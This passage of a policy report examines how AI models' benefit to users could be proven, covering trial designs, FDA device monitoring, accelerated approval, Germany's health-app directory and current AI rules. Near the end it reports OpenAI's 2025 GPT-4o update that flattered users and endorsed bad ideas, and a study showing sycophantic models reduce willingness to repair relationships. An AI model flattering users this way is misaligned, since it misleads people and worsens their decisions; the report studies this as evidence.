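| 0.1 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0% | +0.20 |

With a σ of 0.1, sharing information across uses makes each estimate about as precise as if the trial had three times as many people. The trial can then include far fewer people if the uses are alike, but if they aren't, the same calculation hides the harm to tenants.

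The evaluator has to estimate σ from the data, and Zhou and Ji point out that this can't be done accurately with few baskets. They simulated trials with four baskets of 20 patients each. Sharing information between baskets made the trial more likely to detect the drug's effect when it worked in all four, but made false successes more common when it worked in only some. A stricter pass mark fixed that, but sharing then usually did worse than separate analysis when the drug worked in only some baskets. Zhou and Ji still favour sharing, mainly between baskets that the drug's mechanism suggests are alike.

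Pooling results can mislead, as a trial of the drug vemurafenib shows. The drug targets a particular mutation, and researchers tested it on several cancers that carry the mutation. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* reports that 42% of the lung cancer patients responded. The investigators analysed each cancer separately and concluded that the mutation was a useful target in some cancers but not in others. A pooled response rate would have understated the drug's effect in lung cancer and overstated it in the cancers where the drug did little.

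A pooled result also depends on who enrolled. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* describes a trial whose ten patient groups, or baskets, had between four and 26 patients each, and explains that the largest baskets dominate a pooled estimate when effects differ. In a trial of a chat assistant, people drafting letters would far outnumber people facing eviction, so the pooled result would mostly reflect the assistant's effect on the letter writers.

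General purpose models have no equivalent of a drug's mechanism, so a reasonable compromise is to group the uses before the trial, for example by whether the user can easily check the answer, and to share information only within each group. The evaluator should also publish the result for each use based on its own data alone, so that readers can see how sharing changed the result.

### Deciding who gets the model

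Once researchers have chosen the uses, they have to create a fair comparison. They have four main options:

| Design | Who gets what | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | A random half of participants may use the model | The effect of having access |
| Randomised encouragement | Everyone may use it, and a random half get a reminder, a lesson or a free subscription | The effect on people who use it because of the encouragement |
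| Staggered rollout | Whole workplaces get it in a random order | The effect of access on a workplace |
| Non-inferiority trial | A random half get the new version and the rest get the old one | Whether the new version is worse by more than a set margin |

In a randomised access trial, researchers compare everyone who was allowed to use the model, including people who never opened it, with everyone who wasn't. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) argues that the resulting effect estimate may be the one policymakers need, because a university can permit AI but can't force students to use it. Releasing a model also gives people access without requiring them to use it.

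Comparing people who used the model with people who didn't can be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, notes that agents with higher ratings may be less likely to use an AI assistant. Users could then perform worse than non-users even if the assistant helped them. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the effect of access by the difference in use between the groups with and without access. This gives the effect on people who use the model because they have access to it.

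In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers offered patients a health chatbot, but only 17.1% used it. The estimated effects on those users were about five times the effects of the offer. Using the chatbot made patients 16.1 percentage points more likely to have a diagnostic test and seven points less likely to come back within two weeks. The study suggests that wide adoption could change health care substantially, but the effects might be smaller for other patients, since those who used the chatbot may have had more questions for it.

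The division also needs a sensible definition of use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) studied office workers who were randomly assigned licences for the assistant Copilot, many of whom didn't use it regularly. In one analysis, the researchers counted workers as users only if they opened it in at least half the weeks. If people who used it less often also gained, the calculation attributes their gains to the regular users and overstates the effect.

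Randomising access to a chatbot can't show which parts of a conversation helped. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll makes it worse, so they receive very different treatments because of who they are. In a health trial, patients who got follow-up questions from the chatbot might recover faster simply because they were the sort of people who describe their symptoms carefully. To find out whether the questions helped, researchers would have to randomise whether the chatbot is instructed to ask them, much as the Turkish trial varied its chatbot's instructions.

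### Control groups that use AI anyway

Participants in the control group of an AI trial can open a rival chatbot at home, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that ordinary search engines now have AI built in too. If 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use equally good models, the measured difference will be only 60% of the true effect, and the trial will need 2.8 times as many people to detect it. Researchers have responded with restricted laptops and monitoring. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty, so that researchers can exclude their data.

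Whether control participants who use AI are cheating depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. Their use would distort the result of a trial testing whether AI helps people. But a developer seeking permission to release a model is testing whether one more model helps people who already have several, so the control group should use whatever it normally uses.

But that comparison becomes harder to pass as rival models improve. It can also miss large changes that build up gradually, which one of Paskov's interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. Ten successive models could each differ little from the one before, yet together transform or ruin the way pupils learn algebra.

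Participants also know which group they are in. Those without AI may lose motivation, or may work harder to show that they can do without it. In METR's second programming trial, one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR has considered assigning each developer to do all their tasks with AI or all of them without it, so that developers can't hold back particular tasks. But more developers would then refuse to take part, and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect.

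In an encouragement trial, a company could offer a free lesson on using its assistant to a random half of its customers and compare how the two halves fare, without anyone having to give up AI. The drawback is that the trial needs a large sample. If the lesson raises the share of customers who use the assistant from 40% to 50%, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on those extra users averages only 0.02 across the whole group. Detecting it would take 39,200 people in each group, which is feasible for a company that can message millions of customers but not for most university researchers.

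The trial would also not measure the assistant's effect on the 40% who would have used it anyway, who are most of the users. The encouragement itself must not help either. A message that tells a pupil to try the tutor tonight may improve their marks by reminding them to study.

### Whole workplaces, one after another

People share what they get from AI. A solicitor with access may pass a good template to a colleague without it, so both groups improve and the difference between them shrinks. Researchers can prevent most of this by randomising whole workplaces, but people in the same office resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. To correct for this, researchers usually multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per workplace and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 20 people per workplace and a ρ of 0.05, the 392 people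 needed in each group become 764, or about 39 workplaces.

In a staggered rollout, every workplace eventually gets the model, which makes managers more willing to take part. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought such trials would be cheap, because companies often introduce products in phases anyway. A company that set the order by lottery would have a randomised trial.

The main weakness of this design is that it takes months. Workplaces at the end of the queue may buy a rival's model while they wait. Those at the front have had longer to practise. Another interviewee expected that a complete novice might gain little at first but could succeed after six months. A comparison in the sixth month therefore mixes the effect of the model with that of experience using it.

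The model may also change in the meantime. A third interviewee was planning a cybersecurity study when a publicly available model started refusing requests it had previously carried out, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. A trial can still validly estimate the effect of a changing product if updates reach all participants at once, but if an update reaches only some of them, the researchers are no longer testing one treatment. A developer that runs its own trial can freeze the version, but independent researchers usually need the developer's help to do so.

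A staggered rollout is also a partial release, so a law that required proof before release would have to state how many workplaces a developer could supply first, and on what terms.

### When the next version arrives

A researcher who had run a trial in a biology laboratory wrote for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A developer that releases several models a year can't repeat twenty trials for each. It could instead run a non-inferiority trial, which only has to show that the new model isn't worse than the last version by more than a set margin.

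Testing an update this way can take more people than the original trial. If the old version had a benefit of 0.2, a margin of 0.1 would require the update to keep at least half of that benefit. If the two versions are equally good, ruling out a loss of 0.1 takes 1,568 people in each group, four times as many as in the original trial.

Small permitted losses can also add up, as they can over a chain of 510(k) predicates. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software with a margin of five percentage points. Each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Every update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but each pair of updates lowered both measures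 by 1.25 points. After twenty updates, the software would be 12.5 points worse on both.

When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, performance declined consistently. When it compared each update with every version it had approved, and also limited the errors that build up over repeated tests, it kept the decline under control and still approved most real improvements. In another simulation, comparing updates only with the first version let performance swing up and down.

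The successful policy is practical when the outcome is accuracy, because a computer can measure that for many versions at once. It would be much harder to follow when the outcome is benefit to users, because the developer would have to keep old versions running and find people willing to use them.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, examine when a trial of one version of a model can support conclusions about another version that has not been through a trial. One of their examples is hospital software that raises an alert when a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the trial compared this software with no software, and the new version is more accurate and has a higher threshold. The old version would also have raised every alert that the new one raises, and any patient for whom the new version raises no alert resembles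 someone in the trial who had no alert. The trial therefore has data on every situation the new version creates, and those data give a minimum for how well its patients will do.

A version with a lower alert threshold would raise alerts for patients who had never triggered one, and the trial has no data on how those patients fare when they do. If they make up 10% of patients and the outcome is survival, the estimate of the survival rate is uncertain by ten percentage points, no matter how many people the trial enrolled.

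A chatbot is nearly always in this second position, because a new version words almost every answer differently. An evaluator could sort the answers into a few types, such as "see a doctor today" and "wait", and treat answers of the same type as equivalent. That assumes the wording doesn't affect whether people follow the advice, which is doubtful.

The method also assumes that when two models give the same output, people do no worse with the more accurate one. That could be false if people stop checking a model they have come to trust. Chen and Oberst show how a trial can test the assumption by including two versions of the model and comparing outcomes only in cases where both gave the same output. If patients with the more accurate version did worse in those cases, the assumption is false. This is one reason they recommend trying several models at once, which a developer with a large and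 a small version of the same model could easily do.

### What a developer could prove before release

Each of these claims is stronger than the one before. If any of them is true of a frozen version of a model, a developer with enough money and time could prove it before general release.

1. *In a trial, the model helped 13-year-olds who were behind in algebra learn more than a textbook did.* This takes about 800 pupils and a school term. It establishes efficacy for one use.
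2. *Offering the model to ordinary schools helps such pupils, even though teachers decide how much to use it.* If only half the pupils use it, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1, and the trial needs at least 3,136 pupils. It needs more once the researchers allow for pupils in the same school resembling each other.
3. *Offering the model helps people in each of twenty listed uses.* If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, a model that truly helps in all twenty has only about a 1% chance of passing every trial. To give it an 80% chance of passing them all, the developer would need about 36,000 people, even if every effect were as large as 0.2 and the trials ignored the clustering of people in schools and offices.

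The third claim would be very useful because the developer would no longer have to predict the mix of uses. If every listed use has a positive effect, any mix of them has a positive average effect. If legal disputes turned out to be harmful, the developer could still claim, for example, that the average benefit is positive as long as disputes stay below a certain share of use.

No developer could prove before release that people who use the model will be better off on average, because some of them will use it for things that aren't on the list. Suppose the listed uses have an average benefit of +0.09, and a tenth of all use falls outside them. If the unlisted uses were as harmful as the legal disputes in the first example, the overall average would be slightly negative. A trial that let a broad sample use the model freely would include some unlisted uses, but only the ones participants thought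 of during the trial.

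## Evidence gathered after release

Once a model is on general release, its developer can see which uses nobody listed beforehand and how common each one is. A regulator might therefore allow a product's release on limited evidence and have its maker collect the rest from ordinary use. Drug and medical device regulators have long done this. In some of their systems, they only gather reports of problems. In others, they let a maker sell the product temporarily while it works on proving the benefit, and these systems are the more serious alternatives to a trial before release.

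### The FDA's record of device failures

The Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, known as MAUDE, is the FDA's main record of problems with devices already on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and health professionals can report voluntarily.

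Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for AI devices and found 943 reports for 823 devices between 2010 and 2023. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app together accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper also says that more than 98% of reports came from fewer than five devices, but this seems inconsistent with its own breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%. With either figure, the database contains almost no information about most AI devices.

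The reports that do exist have large gaps. All of them omitted the location of the event, which is a serious loss for AI because a program can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. In addition, 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general.

Even complete reports can be misleading. Two of the 943 were filed as deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, but nobody blamed the meter for either one. HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, filed an injury report about a patient whose blocked artery its service had missed, then traced the error to one of its analysts rather than the software. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Babic and colleagues also warn that a company with many reports may just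 be more diligent about filing them.

### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a report, because the company has accepted that it must remove or correct the product, though a correction can be as small as a software fix. Two research teams have studied whether AI devices cleared with less evidence are more likely to be recalled.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported in earlier research for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices whose public files showed no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of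 a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The last column of the table below gives the paper's estimate of the one-year risk of recall for a typical device, meaning a radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no safety reports against it.

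| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year risk (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one in the raw counts, but their risk was only about a third higher in the adjusted estimates. The intervals around those estimates are so wide that the true difference could be large or zero.

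Hardware probably explains part of the drop. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a physical device but only 2.1% of the software-only products, and a scanner with a faulty cable needs a recall however good its AI is. Lee and colleagues didn't list hardware among the things they adjusted for, so their odds ratio may be too high. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for the problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing causes problems that lead to recalls, that adjustment removes some of the effect they were trying to measure. The true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

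Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. It is at least as likely that large companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

(One more figure from Ren and colleagues deserves attention. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries the team searched. Some of that may come from imperfect matching of product names, but it doesn't encourage much faith in incident reports as an early warning.)

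### What failure reports leave out

Suppose hospitals and patients filed every report they should, with every box completed. The database would still be close to useless for judging benefit.

One reason is that MAUDE doesn't count how often a device is used. The 275 reports about the glucose meter could come from 50,000 readings or 50 million, and the rate of reported problems would be very different in each case. The database also has no comparison group, so it can't show how the same patients would have done without the device.

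A worse problem is that a useless product generates no reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which doctors find unhelpful and ignore. Nobody is hurt and nothing has malfunctioned, so nobody has a reason to write to the FDA. It would have been just as hard to learn from reports that computer-aided detection for mammograms didn't help, because a radiologist who finds as many cancers with the software as without it has nothing to report.

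Some faults also can't be detected from a single case. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that isn't an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives a hundred patients the same 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but no individual doctor has seen anything to report.

Drug regulators also rely on voluntary reports, through a more developed system described in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can report a suspected reaction, including the patient. Assessors then grade how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction, sometimes by checking whether it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it. Companies also have to produce regular safety updates. The paper argues that AI monitoring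 should copy much of this. Software has one advantage, because an engineer can rerun the same input a thousand times without endangering anyone.

Drug surveillance after approval only has to look for harm, because the trials before approval have usually settled whether the drug works. The main weakness of those trials is that they are too small to find rare side effects. Someone who proposes to release an AI product early and "monitor it like a drug" is adopting the surveillance without the earlier trials that establish efficacy.

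A deployment in Kenya shows that counting good and bad events can leave it unclear whether a model helps overall. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews two studies of a language model that advised primary care clinicians there. In records from 16 clinics, reviewers judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the bad advice reached the final notes. In 118 visits (8.0%), the model's advice fully addressed an existing risk. An evaluator would have wanted to switch the model off after seeing only the first figure, or to expand its use after seeing only the second. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in the rate of treatment failure at 14 days.

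### Permission first, proof later

Monitoring can be more useful if the regulator makes it a condition of permission and decides in advance what the maker must find out. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device before sale, in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible forms of monitoring, including repeating the benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the device's output, and watching for declining performance. The agency would hold manufacturers responsible, but MedTech Dive reports that hospitals, clinicians and insurers might also have a role.

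All these methods check whether the device still gives good answers. They would catch an insulin assistant that began to recommend strange doses after an update to its model, but they wouldn't show whether patients who use the assistant have better blood sugar than patients who don't. If the FDA accepted that uncertainty at the start, it would remain years later, however carefully the maker monitored the product.

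Lenz points out that FDA guidance already lets data collected after sale settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Lee and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a clearance would lapse unless the company supplied confirmatory data in time.

#### TEMPO

The FDA is already trying a bolder approach in a small pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which lets selected companies offer a digital health device without the usual authorisation. The device must be for one of four groups of conditions, such as diabetes or depression. A clinician has to supervise the treatment, and the FDA excludes products that could pose a serious risk. Patients get the device through ACCESS, a new Medicare payment scheme that rewards providers when patients' health improves.

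FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* lists what the agency may ask of a company: evidence that the device is adequately safe, a "reasonable expectation" that it could help, numerical goals for patient outcomes, a plan for analysing the data, and interim reports, perhaps every six months. The agency expects the company to eventually apply for proper authorisation using the pilot data, but it discusses the timetable with each company and has published no common deadline. It plans to take about ten manufacturers in each of the four areas.

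Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* describes the four companies the FDA had chosen for its TEMPO pilot by August 21, 2026. Dexcom combines glucose readings with AI-driven advice, Cadence has a tool for adjusting blood pressure medication, and SonderMind has an app for people already in treatment for depression or anxiety. Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Cadence and Limbic both use generative AI. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for these uses. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* explains that providers must also get "enhanced consent", which means telling patients that the device is part of a pilot and that some of their data will go to the FDA.

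TEMPO improves on incident reports because companies have to record how patients do, including those who come to no harm. Its weakness is what those results are compared with. The published terms call for performance goals, which usually means fixed targets, and don't mention a control group. People tend to look for help with depression when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better three months later anyway. A 45% recovery rate among Limbic's patients would be a good result if 30% would have recovered without the calls, but it would show no benefit if 45% would have. The FDA could largely solve this by having providers offer the service to a random half of eligible patients first and to the rest some months later.

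#### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has made permission depend on physician supervision rather than on outcomes. The state began a pilot on October 5, 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews each decision afterwards up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

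This resembles a junior doctor's supervised practice and tests much the same thing. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious mistakes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 without a serious mistake, it could be as high as 0.6%. Such a rate would be tolerable for acne cream but not for insulin. The scheme doesn't measure whether patients' skin clears up, but this gap matters less than it does for TEMPO because drug trials have already shown that the creams work.

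### The record of accelerated drug approval

Since 1992, the United States has allowed some drugs onto the market before their clinical benefit is proven. The FDA created this process, called accelerated approval, during the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while trials ran. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. Pembrolizumab received accelerated approval in 2017 for tumours in any organ.

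Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined what happened to the cancer drugs after approval. They counted each use of a drug separately and found 46 that the FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017, which left more than five years to gather the proof.

| Outcome | Uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
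| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Still undecided, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 (15%) |
| **Longer survival or better quality of life shown in a confirmatory trial** | **20 (43%)** |

So fewer than half had proved what patients would call a benefit. The FDA had still given regular approval to 29, so at least nine received it without such proof. Many conversions to regular approval relied on another surrogate, most often the time before the cancer grew. Under the scheme, evidence about patients is supposed to eventually replace evidence about a surrogate, but quite often a slightly better surrogate replaced a weaker one.

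Drugs could stay on sale for years after failing a confirmatory trial. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found that it made no difference. The agency proposed to withdraw it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawals and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

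That second power addresses a problem that AI developers would also face. Once a drug is on sale, few patients will join a trial that might give them a placebo. METR had the same difficulty with programmers, who by late 2025 didn't want to do tasks without AI. A developer that releases a model and promises a trial afterwards may no longer be able to recruit a control group.

The scheme's defenders can point out that a drug without proven benefit may still work, and that patients whose drugs did work got them years earlier. For someone with an untreatable cancer, a 43% chance that a drug will later be shown to help may be well worth taking. The argument depends on the lack of alternatives, though, so it applies less well to a pupil who could learn algebra from a textbook.

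### Germany's provisional listing of health apps

Germany runs a similar scheme for software, with much shorter deadlines. Since 2020 doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps, and the public insurers pay for any app in an official directory. A company that can already show a benefit gets a permanent place. One that can't may apply for a provisional place if it has preliminary data and a plan for a study with a comparison group. It then has 12 months to deliver the results, and the regulator can grant up to 12 more. If the results don't show a benefit, the regulator removes the app from the directory. Benefits can include improvements in care, such as helping patients follow their treatment, as well as better health.

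Most companies chose to be paid before proving a benefit. By the end of 2024 the directory had admitted 68 apps, according to the association of German public insurers, and only about a dozen had proved a benefit on entry. Of the other 56 or so, which started on probation, most of those whose probation had ended had won a permanent place. About ten apps had left the directory, including M-sense, a migraine app removed in 2022 after its trial failed to show an effect. Even if every app still on probation passes, about four in five of the apps that started on probation will have succeeded.

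That is far higher than the 43% for cancer drugs because the apps were held to a lower standard. The cancer figure is based on longer survival or better quality of life. The apps' trials mostly compared people who had the app with people who got their usual care or waited for access, and asked them how they felt. Participants knew which group they were in, so someone who has spent twelve weeks on a depression app may report feeling better partly because they expected to.

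Still, the German scheme has largely avoided the worst feature of the American one, where products can stay on sale for years after their evidence is due. The German deadline is short, and an app is removed by default if its maker submits no evidence. Companies set their own price for the first year, at around €500 on average for a typical course of use, and the negotiated price after that has averaged less than half as much. Insurers complain, with some justification, that they pay the most for an app while nobody knows whether it works. A 2024 law will also tie at least a fifth of the price to measured results, but the data for this include how much patients use the app and how satisfied they are.

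The scheme works because each app has a stated use. M-sense was for migraine, so its trial could show that it didn't help migraine patients. A chat assistant admitted on the same terms would have a year to prove its efficacy, but it would have no stated use to test.

### What the developers of general models can observe

Developers of general purpose models have the information that MAUDE lacks. A company that sells software to hospitals often doesn't see the images that go into it or learn what happened to the patients. The developer of a chat assistant runs the model on its own computers, so it can count every conversation and knows which version produced each answer. If it finds 200 dangerous answers about medication, it can work out whether they were out of a thousand answers or ten million.

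A developer can also control which users get which version. Software companies commonly release an update to a small share of users first, and choosing those users at random turns the release into a trial. Detecting an effect of only 0.01 standard deviations takes 156,800 people in each group, which is more than a university could realistically recruit but a tiny fraction of a popular assistant's users. No one has to go without AI, because the control group keeps the old version for a few more weeks.

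These advantages are remarkable, but they are limited to what happens in the chat. The log records a tenant's question about an eviction notice and the model's reply, but not whether the tenant kept the flat. To find out, the developer has to ask, and the answers can mislead. Suppose it writes to 100,000 such tenants, half of whom kept their homes. If 6% of the tenants who kept their homes reply, but only 3% of those who had to move, two-thirds of the replies will come from tenants who kept their homes. Uneven response rates would distort a comparison between randomly chosen groups using different versions of the model less than they would a simple survey, provided that the version didn't affect who replied.

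A randomised release also compares the new model only with the old one, so it can't show that either helps. A developer could get closer to showing a benefit by testing a single feature. It might offer a tutoring mode to a random half of the schools that sign up, make the others wait a term, and compare the pupils' marks in an exam taken without AI. The schools would have to share the marks, which requires consent and care with privacy, but Google's work in Sierra Leone suggests that developers can get such data.

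Developers mostly publish evidence about how people use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported what people ask their assistants to do and how the mix of requests is changing. They have also made some attempts to study how using the assistants affects people. In 2025 Anthropic analysed conversations in which people sought emotional support from Claude, and found that they tended to sound slightly more positive by the end. The company cautioned that the analysis captured only what people wrote in one conversation and didn't show a lasting benefit.

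The same year, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend on it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether ChatGPT was good for its users overall. It did measure how people were doing outside their conversations with the chatbot, which most data published by developers do not.

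### Satisfaction and repeat use

Developers also have a great deal of data on whether users like an answer and whether they come back. Both can look like evidence of benefit, since adults are usually fair judges of their own interests. Someone who has paid for an assistant every month for two years probably gets something out of it. For a recipe or a wedding speech, the user's opinion may be the best evidence available.

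Evidence from users is much weaker where they can't see the result. METR's first group of programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they were experts judging work they knew well. A tenant who receives a confident but wrong account of housing law has no way to know that it deserves a low rating until the hearing.

User approval can diverge widely from quality, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their worst ideas, and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped to cause the problem. In a randomised comparison before the full release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was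 slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and released it.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) then studied the effect directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. People discussed a personal conflict with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those whose model took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer that judged the two versions on satisfaction and repeat use would have released the one that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

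Both measures also leave out people who gave up. If 600 of the first 1,000 users find an assistant useless and stop opening it, a survey of current users will reach only the 400 who liked it. For some uses, a return visit is a bad sign. Someone whose symptom adviser correctly told them that a rash would clear up by Friday has no reason to return, while someone who got three different answers may keep coming back.

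## Whether release should depend on proof of efficacy

A developer can test whether its model helps people with a given use, either in a trial before release or in a randomised rollout afterwards. No American or European rule requires developers of general purpose models to do either. Whether a rule should require this depends on how valuable the evidence would be and what people would lose while waiting for it.

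### What the rules ask for now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating general purpose models as products. Since August 2025 it has required developers to keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on a model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

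The documentation has to list the tasks the model is intended to perform. This is less specific than a statement of intended use, because a developer can write "translation, writing and data analysis" without naming any users or conditions. The developer also doesn't have to show that the model leaves anyone better off. The Act requires more in areas it calls high-risk, such as hiring and exam marking, where an AI system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", though accuracy is only the second of Fryback and Thornbury's six levels of efficacy.

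American arrangements are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that six companies promised the White House in September. Each company should monitor its models for dangers, including cyber, biological and chemical ones. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of the board should receive the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Stan reports that the companies have agreed to have minimum standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. These layers do not require evidence of efficacy, so an auditor could approve all four at a company whose AI tutor does not help students learn.

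Government testers also see some models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

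CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The order behind the framework deals only with cyber capabilities, so the unpublished text is unlikely to require proof of benefit.

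### Weighing a risk against an unknown benefit

Some chemotherapy drugs cause hair loss and occasionally kill patients. Oncologists prescribe them because the cancer is more dangerous, but nobody would accept them for a cold. The AI Now Institute uses this kind of comparison to argue for demanding evidence of efficacy. It says AI will always do some harm, so a regulator has to ask whether the benefits are larger, and can't answer without evidence of what they are.

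Suppose a chat assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 50,000. It is probably still worth having if, in the same number of conversations, it persuades two people to go to hospital in time who would otherwise have stayed at home, but not if those two would have gone anyway. A regulator that knows only the rate of dangerous advice can't tell these cases apart.

AI Now's argument is weaker for dangers to outsiders. If a model could help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, a regulator doesn't need to know how well the model drafts leases. The regulator can set a limit on the danger and refuse any model that exceeds it, which is roughly the aim of safety testing. So the argument mostly supports asking for evidence of benefit where the harm falls on users or on people they use the model on, such as job applicants.

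### Why a company might not run the trial unasked

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that developers prove their most capable AI models safe before release, tells this story because no law had required Massengill to test for toxicity. Congress required proof of safety the following year.

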